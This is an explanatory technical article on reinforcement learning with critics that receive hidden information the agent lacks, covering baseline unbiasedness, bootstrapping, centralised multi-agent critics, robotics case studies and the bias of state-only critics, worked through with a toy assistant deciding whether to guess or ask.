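# Reinforcement learning with a critic that sees more than the agent

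## Agents, critics and hidden information

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward measures how well it did, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Many of these procedures train two models together: an agent, or actor, that chooses what to do, and a critic that predicts how much reward the agent will go on to collect. The procedure compares that prediction with the reward the agent actually collects. The critic is not needed after training, and *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2022) calls it "merely a training construct".

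The critic can therefore have information that the agent will never get. A robot at work has only its camera images, but when it practises in a simulator, the software holds the exact position of every object. Engineers can pass those positions to the critic, as Pinto and colleagues did in 2018 in an early study of robot learning. Similarly, a language model practising mathematics doesn't see the answer key, but its critic can. This arrangement is called asymmetric actor-critic. Most papers call the extra input privileged information; to the agent, it is hidden information. A critic that gets it is a privileged critic, and one that gets only what the agent gets is a symmetric critic.

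It isn't obvious that giving the critic information the agent lacks is sound. The agent has to act well without that information, and the critic's feedback could perhaps train it to act as though the information were available. Whether that happens depends on how the training procedure uses the critic's output, and explaining this precisely requires some definitions.

(The word "asymmetric" also has an unrelated use, for an actor and a critic of different sizes: Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, train a large language model with the help of small critics, and Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, pair a large proprietary model with a smaller open one, and neither critic gets hidden information.)

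### An assistant that can guess or ask

Take an assistant whose user wants one of two things, A or B, with equal probability. The opening message doesn't reveal which. The assistant can deliver A, deliver B, or ask first. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Asking costs 0.1, after which the user answers truthfully and the assistant delivers the right thing, for 0.9 in all. So a guess is worth 0.5 on average and a question is worth 0.9, and a good assistant asks. (If a question cost more than 0.5, guessing would be the better habit.)

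An agent's **policy** is the rule by which it picks its actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent as keeping an internal state, using the policy to choose an action from that state, and updating the state when the next observation arrives. The fullest internal state is the whole **history** $h$, everything the agent has observed and done so far. The policy then gives a probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ for each action $a$. For an assistant, the history is the conversation. What counts as one action is a modelling choice. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat each token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at one step, as an action, with the prompt and the tokens so far as the history and a reward only at the end of the response. Here a whole message counts as one action, which keeps the arithmetic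 short.

A problem of this sort is called a **partially observable Markov decision process**, or POMDP. It has a state $s$ that the agent does not see, here the user's goal and the stage of the conversation. It also has a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes in each state, and a reward function $R(s, a)$. The agent can have a **belief**, the probability distribution $\Pr(s \mid h)$ over hidden states given the history $h$. The assistant starts with a belief of one half for each goal, and a truthful answer to its question moves all the probability to the true one. Baisero and Amato note that the belief keeps all the information in the history that is useful for acting optimally.

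The **return** is the total reward from some point to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Work on language models often sets it to 1, and the sums below do the same. The field relies mainly on two averages of the return. The **value** of a history, $V(h) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t = h]$, is the expected return if the agent continues with its current policy. The **action value**, $Q(h, a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t = h, a_t = a]$, is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then continues with that policy. The **advantage** of the action, $Q(h, a) - V(h)$, is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour at that point.

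Suppose that partway through training the assistant asks 50% of the time, delivers A 40% of the time and delivers B 10% of the time. Asking has an action value of 0.9 and either guess has 0.5, so the value of the opening message is 0.7. The advantage of asking is therefore +0.2, and the advantage of either guess is −0.2. In any one conversation, one guess would earn 1 and the other 0, but the advantage averages over the agent's belief, which gives A and B equal probability of being right.

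### Pushing the policy uphill

A **policy gradient** method changes the agent's parameters $\theta$ (for a neural network, its weights) in whichever direction raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ fastest. That direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the action just taken more likely. The procedure runs many episodes, changes $\theta$ in these directions after each one in proportion to the return, and relies on the updates being correct on average.

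The average is correct, but single episodes can mislead. Suppose one parameter controls how inclined the assistant is to ask, on the usual logistic scale, and the split between A and B is fixed. When the assistant asks half the time, the gradient term is +0.5 for an episode in which it asked and −0.5 for one in which it guessed. An episode with a question then contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = +0.45. A lucky guess contributes 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5, a stronger push away from asking than an episode with a question gives towards it. An unlucky guess contributes nothing, since its return is 0. Half of the episodes contain a question, a quarter a lucky guess and a quarter an unlucky one, so the average contribution is +0.1, which favours asking more often. But the variance of the contributions is 0.154, so their standard deviation is about four times the average.

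The standard remedy is to subtract a **baseline**, a prediction of the return, from the return itself. With the value 0.7 as the baseline, a question contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.1, a lucky guess −0.15, and an unlucky guess +0.35. The unlucky guess now counts against guessing because its return of 0 is below the baseline. The average is still +0.1, but the variance falls to 0.031, about a fifth of what it was.

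That the average stays put is no accident of these numbers. For any baseline $b(h)$, the amount it adds to the gradient is, on average over the agent's actions,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[b(h)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid h)\big] &= b(h) \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid h) \\
&= b(h) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid h) \\
&= b(h)\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = b(h)\, \nabla 1 = 0.
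\end{aligned}
$$

The probabilities cancel in the second line because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$. The third line follows because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The baseline doesn't have to be accurate for this to hold, and an inaccurate one only adds noise. In the example, a baseline of 1.0 would be too high by 0.3, but the average contribution would still be +0.1.

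The proof does require that $b$ can come outside the sum over actions. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) notes that a baseline that varies with the action has to stay inside the sum, which then need not be zero.

### What the baseline may know

Now give the baseline some extra information $z$ that the agent lacks, and write it $b(h, z)$. The first line of the proof averages over actions with the probabilities $\pi(a \mid h)$. For a given $h$ and $z$ the correct probabilities are $\Pr(a \mid h, z)$. If these are the same, the other lines go through unchanged with $b(h, z)$ in place of $b(h)$, and the total is again zero. So the condition is

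$$\Pr(a \mid h, z) = \pi(a \mid h),$$

or in words: once the history is known, $z$ says nothing further about which action the agent is taking now. Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, proved this for outside influences on a system, such as the arrival of jobs at a server. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for any extra variable that meets the condition, and Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, apply it to language models.

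The present hidden state meets this condition automatically. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$ alone, so the state can be correlated with the action only through the history. In the example, the user's goal is such a state. A critic that sees the goal should predict 0.85 for the opening message if the user wants A and 0.55 if the user wants B, since this assistant guesses A more often than B. The two predictions average to the old 0.7. With them as the baseline, the average push towards asking is still +0.1, so the assistant still learns to ask, and the variance drops a little further, from 0.031 to 0.026.

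Mesnard and colleagues give a more everyday example. Alice, new in town, joins a football game, plays rather badly, and wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Plain policy gradient reinforces everything Alice did. A baseline that takes Megan's skill into account would have predicted the win, leaving little to reinforce. The baseline can use Megan's skill because Alice did not affect it, but not the number of goals Megan scored, since Alice's passes may have contributed to them.

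The variable $z$ may contain information about the future as well as the present. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, an agent assigns incoming jobs to one of two servers and observes only the lengths of the queues. Later arrivals affect the return, which can be low after a good decision if a burst of large jobs follows, or high after a bad one if few jobs arrive. The baseline received the entire sequence of later arrivals, which the agent could not have known. The agent's actions don't affect these arrivals, so the condition holds. The variance of the gradient was 50 times lower than with an ordinary baseline, and the reward in testing was 33% higher.

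Training goes wrong when $z$ contains information about the action. Suppose the critic's extra input for the assistant's first turn records whether the assistant asked a question. The critic's predictions are then as accurate as possible, 0.9 for conversations with a question and 0.5 for those without. But subtracting them makes the average push towards asking zero, when it should be +0.1. The baseline has removed the difference that the agent was supposed to learn from, so the assistant will keep guessing half the time. From the next turn onwards, the same record is harmless because it is already part of the history. For a language model, Venkatraman and colleagues rule out later tokens of the same response, its own reward, and any feedback that the response provokes. They allow a reference answer that existed beforehand, and also other responses to the same prompt along with their rewards,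 provided the model produced those responses independently.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A popular baseline for language models, the average reward of a group of responses to one prompt, violates it because the average includes the reward of the response being evaluated. But Han and Hu show that this only multiplies the whole gradient by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, or 7/8 for a group of eight, and a slightly larger step size makes up for it.

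The proof that a baseline never biases the gradient averages over actions using the probabilities of the policy being trained. In practice, one program generates the responses quickly and another computes the gradients, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Weighting each response by the ratio of the two probabilities corrects the average exactly, but engineers usually clip or truncate that ratio because extreme weights make training unstable. Han and Hu also find that with clipped ratios, even adding a constant to all rewards can shift the gradient, so the proof applies only without clipping.

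### Bootstrapping

A critic can do more than supply a baseline. The procedure may also put the critic's prediction in place of rewards that the agent has yet to collect, which is called **bootstrapping**. Its simplest form replaces the return minus the baseline with the temporal-difference error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t),$$

where the hat marks a learned estimate of the value. When the assistant asks, it pays 0.1 and reaches a history that contains the user's answer. From there an accurate critic predicts 1. The error is −0.1 + 1 − 0.7 = +0.2, the advantage of asking, and the procedure has it without waiting for the conversation to finish. In long tasks this removes a great deal of noise.

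The drawback is that the critic's mistakes now matter. If it has not yet learned what an answered question is worth and still predicts 0.7 after the answer, the error becomes −0.1 + 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1, and training discourages the assistant from asking. The guarantee from the previous pages covers the subtracted prediction $\hat V(h_t)$, which the action can't affect, but not $\hat V(h_{t+1})$, which depends on what the agent just did. Baisero and Amato describe bootstrapping as accepting some modelling bias in exchange for less variance, and Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) note in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the estimate is unbiased if the critic is perfect.

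Most current methods let the engineer choose a point between the extremes, by adding up the errors of all later steps with shrinking weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, the procedure uses only the first error and relies entirely on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus the baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments, so that the hidden information they gave the critic could affect training only by reducing noise.

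### Predicting the reward and deciding it

A **judge** is whatever produces the scores that serve as the reward, such as the 1 earned for delivering A to a user who wanted A. In a game, the judge is the rules. In mathematics, it may be a program that compares the response with the answer key. For an open-ended assistant, it is often a person or another language model that reads the conversation and gives a score. The judge defines the agent's objective by setting the reward, whereas a critic predicts the return and leaves the objective unchanged.

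A reward and a rise in the critic's prediction are easy to confuse because they affect the agent in much the same way. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compare the critic to what psychologists call conditioned reinforcement. People work for money because having it predicts other rewards. Similarly, an agent whose reward is a long way off learns in the meantime from changes in the critic's estimates.

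Hiding the goal from the critic affects training differently from hiding it from the judge. At $\lambda = 1$, if the assistant's critic can't see the goal, the gradient is noisier but has the same average, so the assistant still learns to ask. A judge that can't see the goal can't tell a right delivery from a wrong one. If it gives 1 to any delivery that looks competent and still subtracts 0.1 for a question, guessing scores 1 and asking scores 0.9. Training will then produce an assistant that never asks, and a better critic will only speed this up. Hidden information is therefore helpful to the critic but close to essential for a judge that scores an assistant on a goal the user has not stated. A judge that has such information is a privileged judge. The baseline condition doesn't apply to it, because a judge may use the finished response and usually must.

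Papers use the word "critic" in several senses. Venkatraman and colleagues use it interchangeably with "value function", which is the older sense, but in work on language models a "critic" may also be a model that grades responses and whose grades are the reward. Jiang and colleagues use it for a model that reads the actor's proposed message while the system is in use and returns written comments for a revision. Because the word is ambiguous, it is safer to check whether the model's output enters the formulas as $r$ or as $\hat V$.

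## The asymmetric actor-critic in robots, games and teams of agents

Robots learn slowly and can damage themselves or their surroundings while learning, so engineers often train a policy in a simulator and then copy it onto the robot. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, gave the simulator's coordinates to the critic and camera images to the actor. They also trained a version in which the critic got images too. Later work has reported successful robots more often than it has made this comparison.

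### A robot arm trained on images

Their hardest simulated task is to pick up a block with a robot arm and move it to a given point in the air. The actor gets a 100-by-100-pixel colour and depth image of the scene and a second image that shows the block at its goal. The critic gets the goal's coordinates and the positions and velocities of the block and the arm's joints. One image contains 40,000 numbers, while the critic's input is a short list. The reward is 1 when the block is within a small distance of the goal and 0 otherwise.

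Training runs in a loop:

1. The simulator draws a goal and a starting state, and renders the goal as an image.
2. For 50 steps, the simulator renders the current state, the actor chooses a movement from the image, and the procedure adds noise so that the arm tries new things. About one movement in five is entirely random.
3. A memory stores every step in both forms, as coordinates and as images, with the action and the reward.
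4. The procedure draws random batches from this memory, and trains the critic on the coordinates and the actor on the images.

This critic does more than supply a baseline. The underlying algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient or DDPG, has a policy that outputs one definite action, $a = \pi_\theta(o)$, for each observation $o$. The critic estimates the action value $Q(s, a)$ and learns by bootstrapping, towards the target

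$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi_\theta(o')\big),$$

where the primes mark the next step. The actor then follows the slope of the critic's prediction:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(o)\; \nabla_a Q(s, a)\big|_{a = \pi_\theta(o)}\Big].$$

If the critic predicts a higher return for a gripper position slightly further left, the update moves the gripper left. This formula doesn't use the return that the arm actually collected, so the proof that a poor baseline only adds noise doesn't apply. The critic's errors directly affect the policy, which makes a critic that learns quickly and accurately very useful here.

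The actor learns little at first from a reward this rare, because almost every early episode earns nothing. Pinto and colleagues used hindsight experience replay, which stores each step again under a goal that the arm happened to reach later in the episode. A failed attempt thus becomes a successful example of reaching somewhere else. To prepare the actor for a real camera, they also randomised the textures, lighting and camera position in the rendered images.

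In simulation, with five random seeds for each method, policies trained with a critic that saw coordinates did much better than policies trained with a critic that saw images. The researchers then ran policies on a real arm without further training. Each policy attempted each of three tasks five times, with different starting positions and goals.

| Training method | Pick up block | Push block forward | Move block to target |
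|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, critic sees coordinates | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Critic sees images | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Full method without hindsight replay | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Full method without randomised images | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Full method with a fixed camera position | 0/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 |
| Imitating an expert that sees coordinates, simple version | 0/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| Imitating the same expert, interactive version (DAgger) | 3/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

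The top two rows differ only in the critic's input. If the two policies for a task were equally good, five successes and five failures would be divided between them this way only once in 252 times, and it happened on all three tasks. But repeated attempts with one trained policy don't measure how much luck affected its training, so the simulated runs are better evidence on that point. A score of zero also doesn't show whether the version with images was close to succeeding. The policies in the third and fourth rows were trained with the privileged critic and still failed every time, so the critic was only one of several things the robot needed.

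In this experiment, the critic mostly gained a more convenient input. Baisero and Amato point out that each camera image gives a virtually complete, unobstructed view of the workspace, so the tasks are in effect fully observable. A single image doesn't show speed, but in the two simpler simulated tasks the actions set the speed, so the policy could do without it. The coordinates also stay the same when the textures and the camera change, whereas a critic that works from images has to learn to ignore those changes. The experiment is good evidence that an easier input makes for a better critic, but much weaker evidence about agents that lack information they need.

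### Teams that train together and act apart

Pinto and colleagues note that research on teams of agents had already given actors and critics different inputs. Two robots at opposite ends of a table have different views, and each must act without the other's view. While they train in a simulator, a critic can receive both views. Researchers call this centralised training for decentralised execution. Agent $i$ draws its action from $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, where $h_i$ is its own history. A centralised critic can take in the joint history $\mathbf{h}$ of all the agents, their joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and sometimes the state.

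Two methods from 2017 made this design popular. MADDPG extends DDPG to several agents, which may partly compete with each other. Each agent has its own critic, which sees the observations and actions of all the agents. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) trains a cooperative team with a critic that sees the state. Its baseline for one agent is the average of the critic's predictions over that agent's possible actions, with the teammates' actions held fixed. The teammates' simultaneous actions meet the condition for a baseline because, given the agent's own history, they provide no further information about its action.

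Later papers credited centralised critics with easier learning, lower variance, more stable training and better coordination. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) disputed these claims. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to critics that see the state. They conclude that most of the claimed gains are questionable.

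For example, suppose the two robots choose at the same moment whether to lift the table or wait. If both lift, the team's reward is 1. If only one lifts, the table tips and the reward is −1. If both wait, the reward is 0. Early in training, each robot lifts 20% of the time. For either robot, the expected reward is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 for lifting and 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.2 for waiting. Training therefore pushes both robots towards waiting, although lifting together would be best.

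A centralised critic sees both actions and correctly predicts 1 when both robots lift. One might expect this to rescue the team. But neither robot can see what the other is about to do, so a robot that lifts still has a waiting partner four times out of five. The critic's prediction for a lift is +1 in a fifth of cases and −1 in the rest, and the average is again −0.6. The same holds for any team and any accurate critics:

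$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big] = Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

The left side is the value with every agent's history and action known, and the right side is the value with only agent $i$'s known. The policy gradient multiplies the value by $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action, so the two critics give the same gradient on average. Lyu and colleagues prove this for critics that see histories. A centralised critic that sees histories is therefore sound, but it can't fix the failures of cooperation that occur with decentralised critics.

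They also prove that the centralised critic makes the gradient noisier, because its prediction varies with what the partner does, while a decentralised critic averages over what the partner might do. In the example, the centralised critic's prediction for a lift is either +1 or −1, with a variance of 0.64, while an accurate decentralised critic always predicts −0.6. A better-informed baseline reduces noise by removing some of the luck from an actual return, but in this analysis the critic's prediction replaces the return.

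All this assumes that the critics are already accurate. In practice, critics are still learning while they train the agents, and the value of a fully described situation may be easier to learn. This creates a trade-off, so we can't tell from the theory alone which critic is better. Lyu and colleagues compared the types on a wide range of popular benchmarks and found no significant difference on most of them. Decentralised critics did better on tasks that favour stable policies.

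Many of the benchmarks hide little from the agents, which may explain part of this. It also helps to explain why the problems with critics that see only the state, whose bias is unbounded in theory, went unnoticed for so long. According to Lyu and colleagues, COMA's convergence argument holds only when nothing is hidden. They advise against state-only critics where agents have to gather information, and recommend decentralised critics where no simulator is available. If the state is available and worth using, they recommend a critic that also sees the histories.

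A centralised critic helps when the main difficulty is learning to predict the return, but not when it is that the agents can't coordinate without seeing each other. Impressive demonstrations seldom show which difficulty a team faced. In one well-known example, agents learned to use tools while playing hide-and-seek. They were trained with a state-based critic, but Lyu and colleagues observe that work of this kind doesn't focus on what the critic contributed.

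In competitive games, the agent lacks its opponent's view. AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, used a value function that received the opponent's observations during training, while the policy received only its own side's. The opponent's hidden army strongly predicts who will win, and a baseline can use it like any other part of the current hidden state.

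### Plasma, drones and table tennis

If a robot works after training with a privileged critic, its policy can do without the hidden information. To measure how much the critic contributed, engineers would have to repeat the training and change only the critic's input. *Reinformed Dreamer* (Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues, 2026) cites tokamak control, drone racing and robot table tennis among the impressive results of asymmetric learning, especially with asymmetric critics. These three cases differ a good deal in what they can show.

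The tokamak result belongs on the list only loosely. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that confines plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained one neural network in simulation to control all 19 magnetic coils of a tokamak in Switzerland, with 10,000 commands a second. In one experiment, the network kept the plasma's shape within about 0.75 cm of the target on average, where 2 cm would have been acceptable. In another, it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

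The actor had 50 microseconds to compute each command, so Degrave and colleagues used a small network with no memory. The critic never had to run on the machine, so it could be larger, and it had a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from earlier measurements. But it did not get the simulator's hidden state. The simulator varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between episodes, and the team kept those values out of the learning system because no instrument measures them directly. They mention privileged information for the critic only as a possible extension.

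A memoryless critic with about 266,000 parameters, roughly the actor's size, led to a notably worse policy than the recurrent critic with 718,000. A memoryless critic with 3.4 million parameters still did worse than the recurrent one, so most of the benefit came from memory rather than size. Memory helps because a single measurement doesn't reveal how the plasma is changing. This is clear evidence that a critic can benefit from having more information than its actor, though the extra information was past measurements, which an actor with time to process them could also have used.

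*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that flies using its own camera and motion sensors. Its policy works from 31 numbers: an estimate of the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the location of the next gate's corners, and the previous command. The critic got those numbers plus the drone's exact position, velocity and orientation from the simulator. The policy therefore lacked information about the error in its own estimate, which can be large because motion blur at racing speed makes visual tracking drift. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, including a majority against each of them. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human.

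How much the critic contributed to this result is unknown, because Kaufmann and colleagues didn't vary its input in their simulation experiments. They varied the sensor noise and flight physics, and compared Swift with other controllers. They describe the key to success as a model of sensor and flight errors, which they built from about 50 seconds of real flying. Without such data, none of the three rival methods could finish a lap once the simulation included realistic noise or aerodynamics. Even when the rivals received the same noise model, only Swift reliably completed the track. That comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect either, because the methods differ in other ways.

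The newest case is Ace, a table tennis robot from Sony AI. The main paper on it, *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and covers matches from April 2025. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that Ace won three of its five matches against elite players that month and lost both against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including the world number 26. By then the team had improved the system, and Ace was hitting the ball harder and with more spin, so the later wins can't be attributed to the critic alone.

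Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes a critic with perfect information from the simulator and a policy with only realistic sensor inputs. The *Supplementary Information* (2026) to the *Nature* paper lists those inputs, which include the last 15 estimates of the ball's position and of its spin, the delay on each estimate, the robot's own motion and the kind of shot to play. The policy has to work out where the ball is going from these noisy and slightly late readings. Peter Dürr, the lead engineer, had seen a version of the approach work for GT Sophy, Sony's AI driver in the racing game Gran Turismo, but did not expect it to work on a physical robot.

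The supplement reports six ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time. The team replayed sensor recordings of 139 serves and 484 strokes from the matches and measured how many balls a simulated Ace returned, with three training runs for each setting. The ablations cover the rate at which the policy acts, the sensor rate, the spin measurement, the sensor noise and delay used in training, and random disturbances when the ball bounces on the table. None of them removes the critic's privileged information.

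One of the six is still relevant to the question. It tested a policy with no spin measurements, which still returned more than 65% of the balls, though that was well below the full system. The policy could infer spin from the ball's path, according to the supplement partly because an extra training task required it to reconstruct the spin. So it had at least two sources of help in learning to infer spin, the extra task and the privileged critic, and the published ablations don't separate their effects. The team also ran internal experiments with the privileged critic. Dürr recalls, "I didn't believe in the privileged-critic approach at the beginning", and says that the results changed his mind, but Sony AI's account gives no figures for them.

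## What goes wrong when the critic sees only the hidden state

Pinto and colleagues trained a critic that received the simulator's coordinates but not the actor's past observations. Baisero and Amato analysed this design and found that it is generally unsound when the agent has incomplete information about the state. The agent's next action depends on what it has observed, and a state-only critic lacks those observations even though it has more information about the world than the agent does.

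In Heaven-Hell, one of Baisero and Amato's test problems, an agent walks along corridors to a fork, where one branch leads to heaven and a reward of 1, and the other to hell and a reward of −1. The agent can't tell which is which unless it first visits a priest at a third dead end. The hidden state consists of the agent's position and the location of heaven. An agent at the fork that has seen the priest can collect the 1, while one that hasn't can only guess, for an average of 0. But the state is the same in both cases, so a state-only critic has to predict the same return for both, and the one they trained did so. They use the term history aliasing for cases like this, where two situations need different predictions but give the critic the same input.

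### A value with no definition

To work out what a state is worth, one needs to know how likely the agent is to take each action there. The agent chooses from its history, so this probability is an average over histories:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid h).$$

The term $\Pr(h \mid s)$ is a problem because the sum covers histories of every length. For the assistant that can guess or ask, the probability that it has already asked, given that the user wants A, is undefined until the turn of the conversation is specified. Specifying the turn defines the probability, but only over histories of that length. Baisero and Amato's Theorem 4.1 therefore states that the value of a state, without a specified time, is generally ill-defined for an agent with memory.

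Training still runs, because each update is an ordinary calculation on recorded data. Baisero and Amato argue that the critic's target will keep shifting with the latest batches, even if the critic learns from full returns. However, Lyu and colleagues, including Baisero, later defined a value for every state under a given policy. They weight each history by how often the agent reaches the state with that history, counting later visits less. The problem in Theorem 4.1 is therefore mainly a missing definition, which is easier to fix than the bias.

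Giving the critic the turn number doesn't remove the bias either. Baisero and Amato note that the value of a state at a given time is well-defined, but leave open whether it is unbiased. A small change to the assistant shows that it can be biased. Suppose the assistant can also open with a pleasantry. It then knows the goal on the second turn in some conversations but not in others, and a critic that sees only the goal and the turn number can't tell these conversations apart.

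### Two histories, one belief

The policy gradient needs the value of the history, $V(h)$. A state-only critic could still stand in for it if its predictions were right on average over the agent's belief:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V(s)\big].$$

By Theorem 4.2, this equality can fail even when $V(s)$ is well-defined. The proof uses two different histories that leave the agent with the same belief. In one of the test problems, for example, an agent can turn left four times or right four times. Either way, it has seen the same views and ends up facing the same way. But an agent whose memory is a neural network may behave differently afterwards, and so earn different returns. The two histories then have different values. The right-hand side of the equation depends only on the belief, so it is the same for both histories and must be wrong for at least one.

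The bias can arise even when the agent always acts the same way under the same belief, though the proof might seem to concern only agents that don't. In Heaven-Hell, visiting the priest changes the agent's belief at the fork, but the state-only critic still fails because it averages over visits to the same state with and without the priest's information.

The bias doesn't depend on memory either. Baisero and Amato give an example in which the world is good or bad for a whole episode, with equal probability. In a good world the signal is always "good", while in a bad one it is "good" or "bad" at random at each step. The agent copies the latest signal and earns 1 whenever it plays "good", so it earns 1 per step in a good world and 0.5 on average in a bad one.

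Suppose the first signal is "good", which raises the probability of a good world to 2/3. If the world is bad, the state-only critic predicts 0.5 for the current step, but the agent has already seen "good" and is about to earn 1. Averaged over both worlds, the critic's prediction is therefore too low by 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. With a discount factor of 0.9, the history is worth 8.5, while the state values average 8.33. More training data won't reduce this small error.

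The error can be much larger when agents gather information. Lyu and colleagues calculate it for Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents face two doors with a tiger behind one. Each round of listening gives the team a reward of −2 and tells each agent the tiger's side with 85% accuracy. Suppose both agents listen twice and then each opens the door that its own observations favour. Opening the doors gives an average reward of −12.175, largely because the team receives −100 if the agents open different doors. The two rounds of listening add −4, so the true value of the first round is −4 − 12.175 = −16.175.

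A state-only critic gives −18.175, because the tiger's position doesn't change and two of every three decisions are to listen. Its estimate therefore gives each round of listening a 2/3 chance of leading to another, which makes three rounds on average instead of two, for a total listening reward of −6. The critic gives the same −18.175 after both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice. By then, opening the right-hand door is worth 19.93, so even listening once more before opening it would be worth about 18. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) says that state-based critics "could be arbitrarily bad" for this kind of reason.

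### When the state does reveal what the agent knows

Theorem 4.3 gives a case in which a state-only critic is sound. It requires that states and observations correspond one to one, and that the agent acts only on its latest observation. The state then determines the agent's observation, and therefore the probability of each action. This holds at every step until the episode ends, so the state values average to the correct history value.

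The tasks of Pinto and colleagues come close to this case, because their policy had no memory and its images hid little that mattered for the task. The match isn't exact, since the images leave out velocities and the randomised textures produce many images of one state. But Baisero and Amato expect a state-only critic to help in nearly fully observable problems, despite the bias.

Ebi and colleagues mention a looser condition, that the history reveals the state exactly. This can't be enough for every agent, because an agent can still act differently after two histories that reveal the same state. It is enough if the agent also bases its actions only on the state it infers.

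### An assistant that learns not to ask

The assistant shows how the bias affects what an agent learns. Its critic now sees the user's goal and nothing else. The goal is a complete state in the technical sense, since together with the assistant's action it determines the reward and the user's reply. (A critic that also saw the stage of the conversation would know whether the user had answered, and would avoid the error below.)

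Let the assistant ask with probability $p$ and otherwise guess A or B with equal probability. After an answer, it always delivers the right thing. The two goals are symmetric, so the critic makes the same prediction $v$ for both. One-step bootstrapping adjusts $v$ until it equals the average of its targets, where each target is the reward plus the critic's prediction for the next step, if there is one. The targets are:

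- **Opening message, once per conversation.** The assistant asks with probability $p$, for a target of $-0.1 + v$. It guesses with probability $1 - p$, for an average target of 0.5.
- **After an answer, in a fraction $p$ of conversations.** The assistant delivers the right thing, for a target of 1.

There are $1 + p$ decisions per conversation on average, so

$$
\begin{aligned}
(1 + p)\,v &= p(-0.1 + v) + 0.5(1 - p) + p \\
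v &= 0.5 + 0.4p.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from subtracting $pv$ from both sides and collecting terms. This is actually the correct value of the opening message, for instance 0.7 when the assistant asks half the time. The mistake comes after the user's answer, when the true value is 1 and the critic still predicts $v$. Asking therefore appears to be worth

$$-0.1 + v = 0.4 + 0.4p,$$

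although its true worth is 0.9. A guess ends the conversation, so its value of 0.5 comes from actual rewards and is correct. Training favours asking only if $0.4 + 0.4p > 0.5$, that is, if $p > 0.25$.

| Probability of asking | Critic's prediction | Apparent worth of asking | Worth of guessing | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.50 | Asks less |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No change |
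| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Asks more |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.50 | Asks more |

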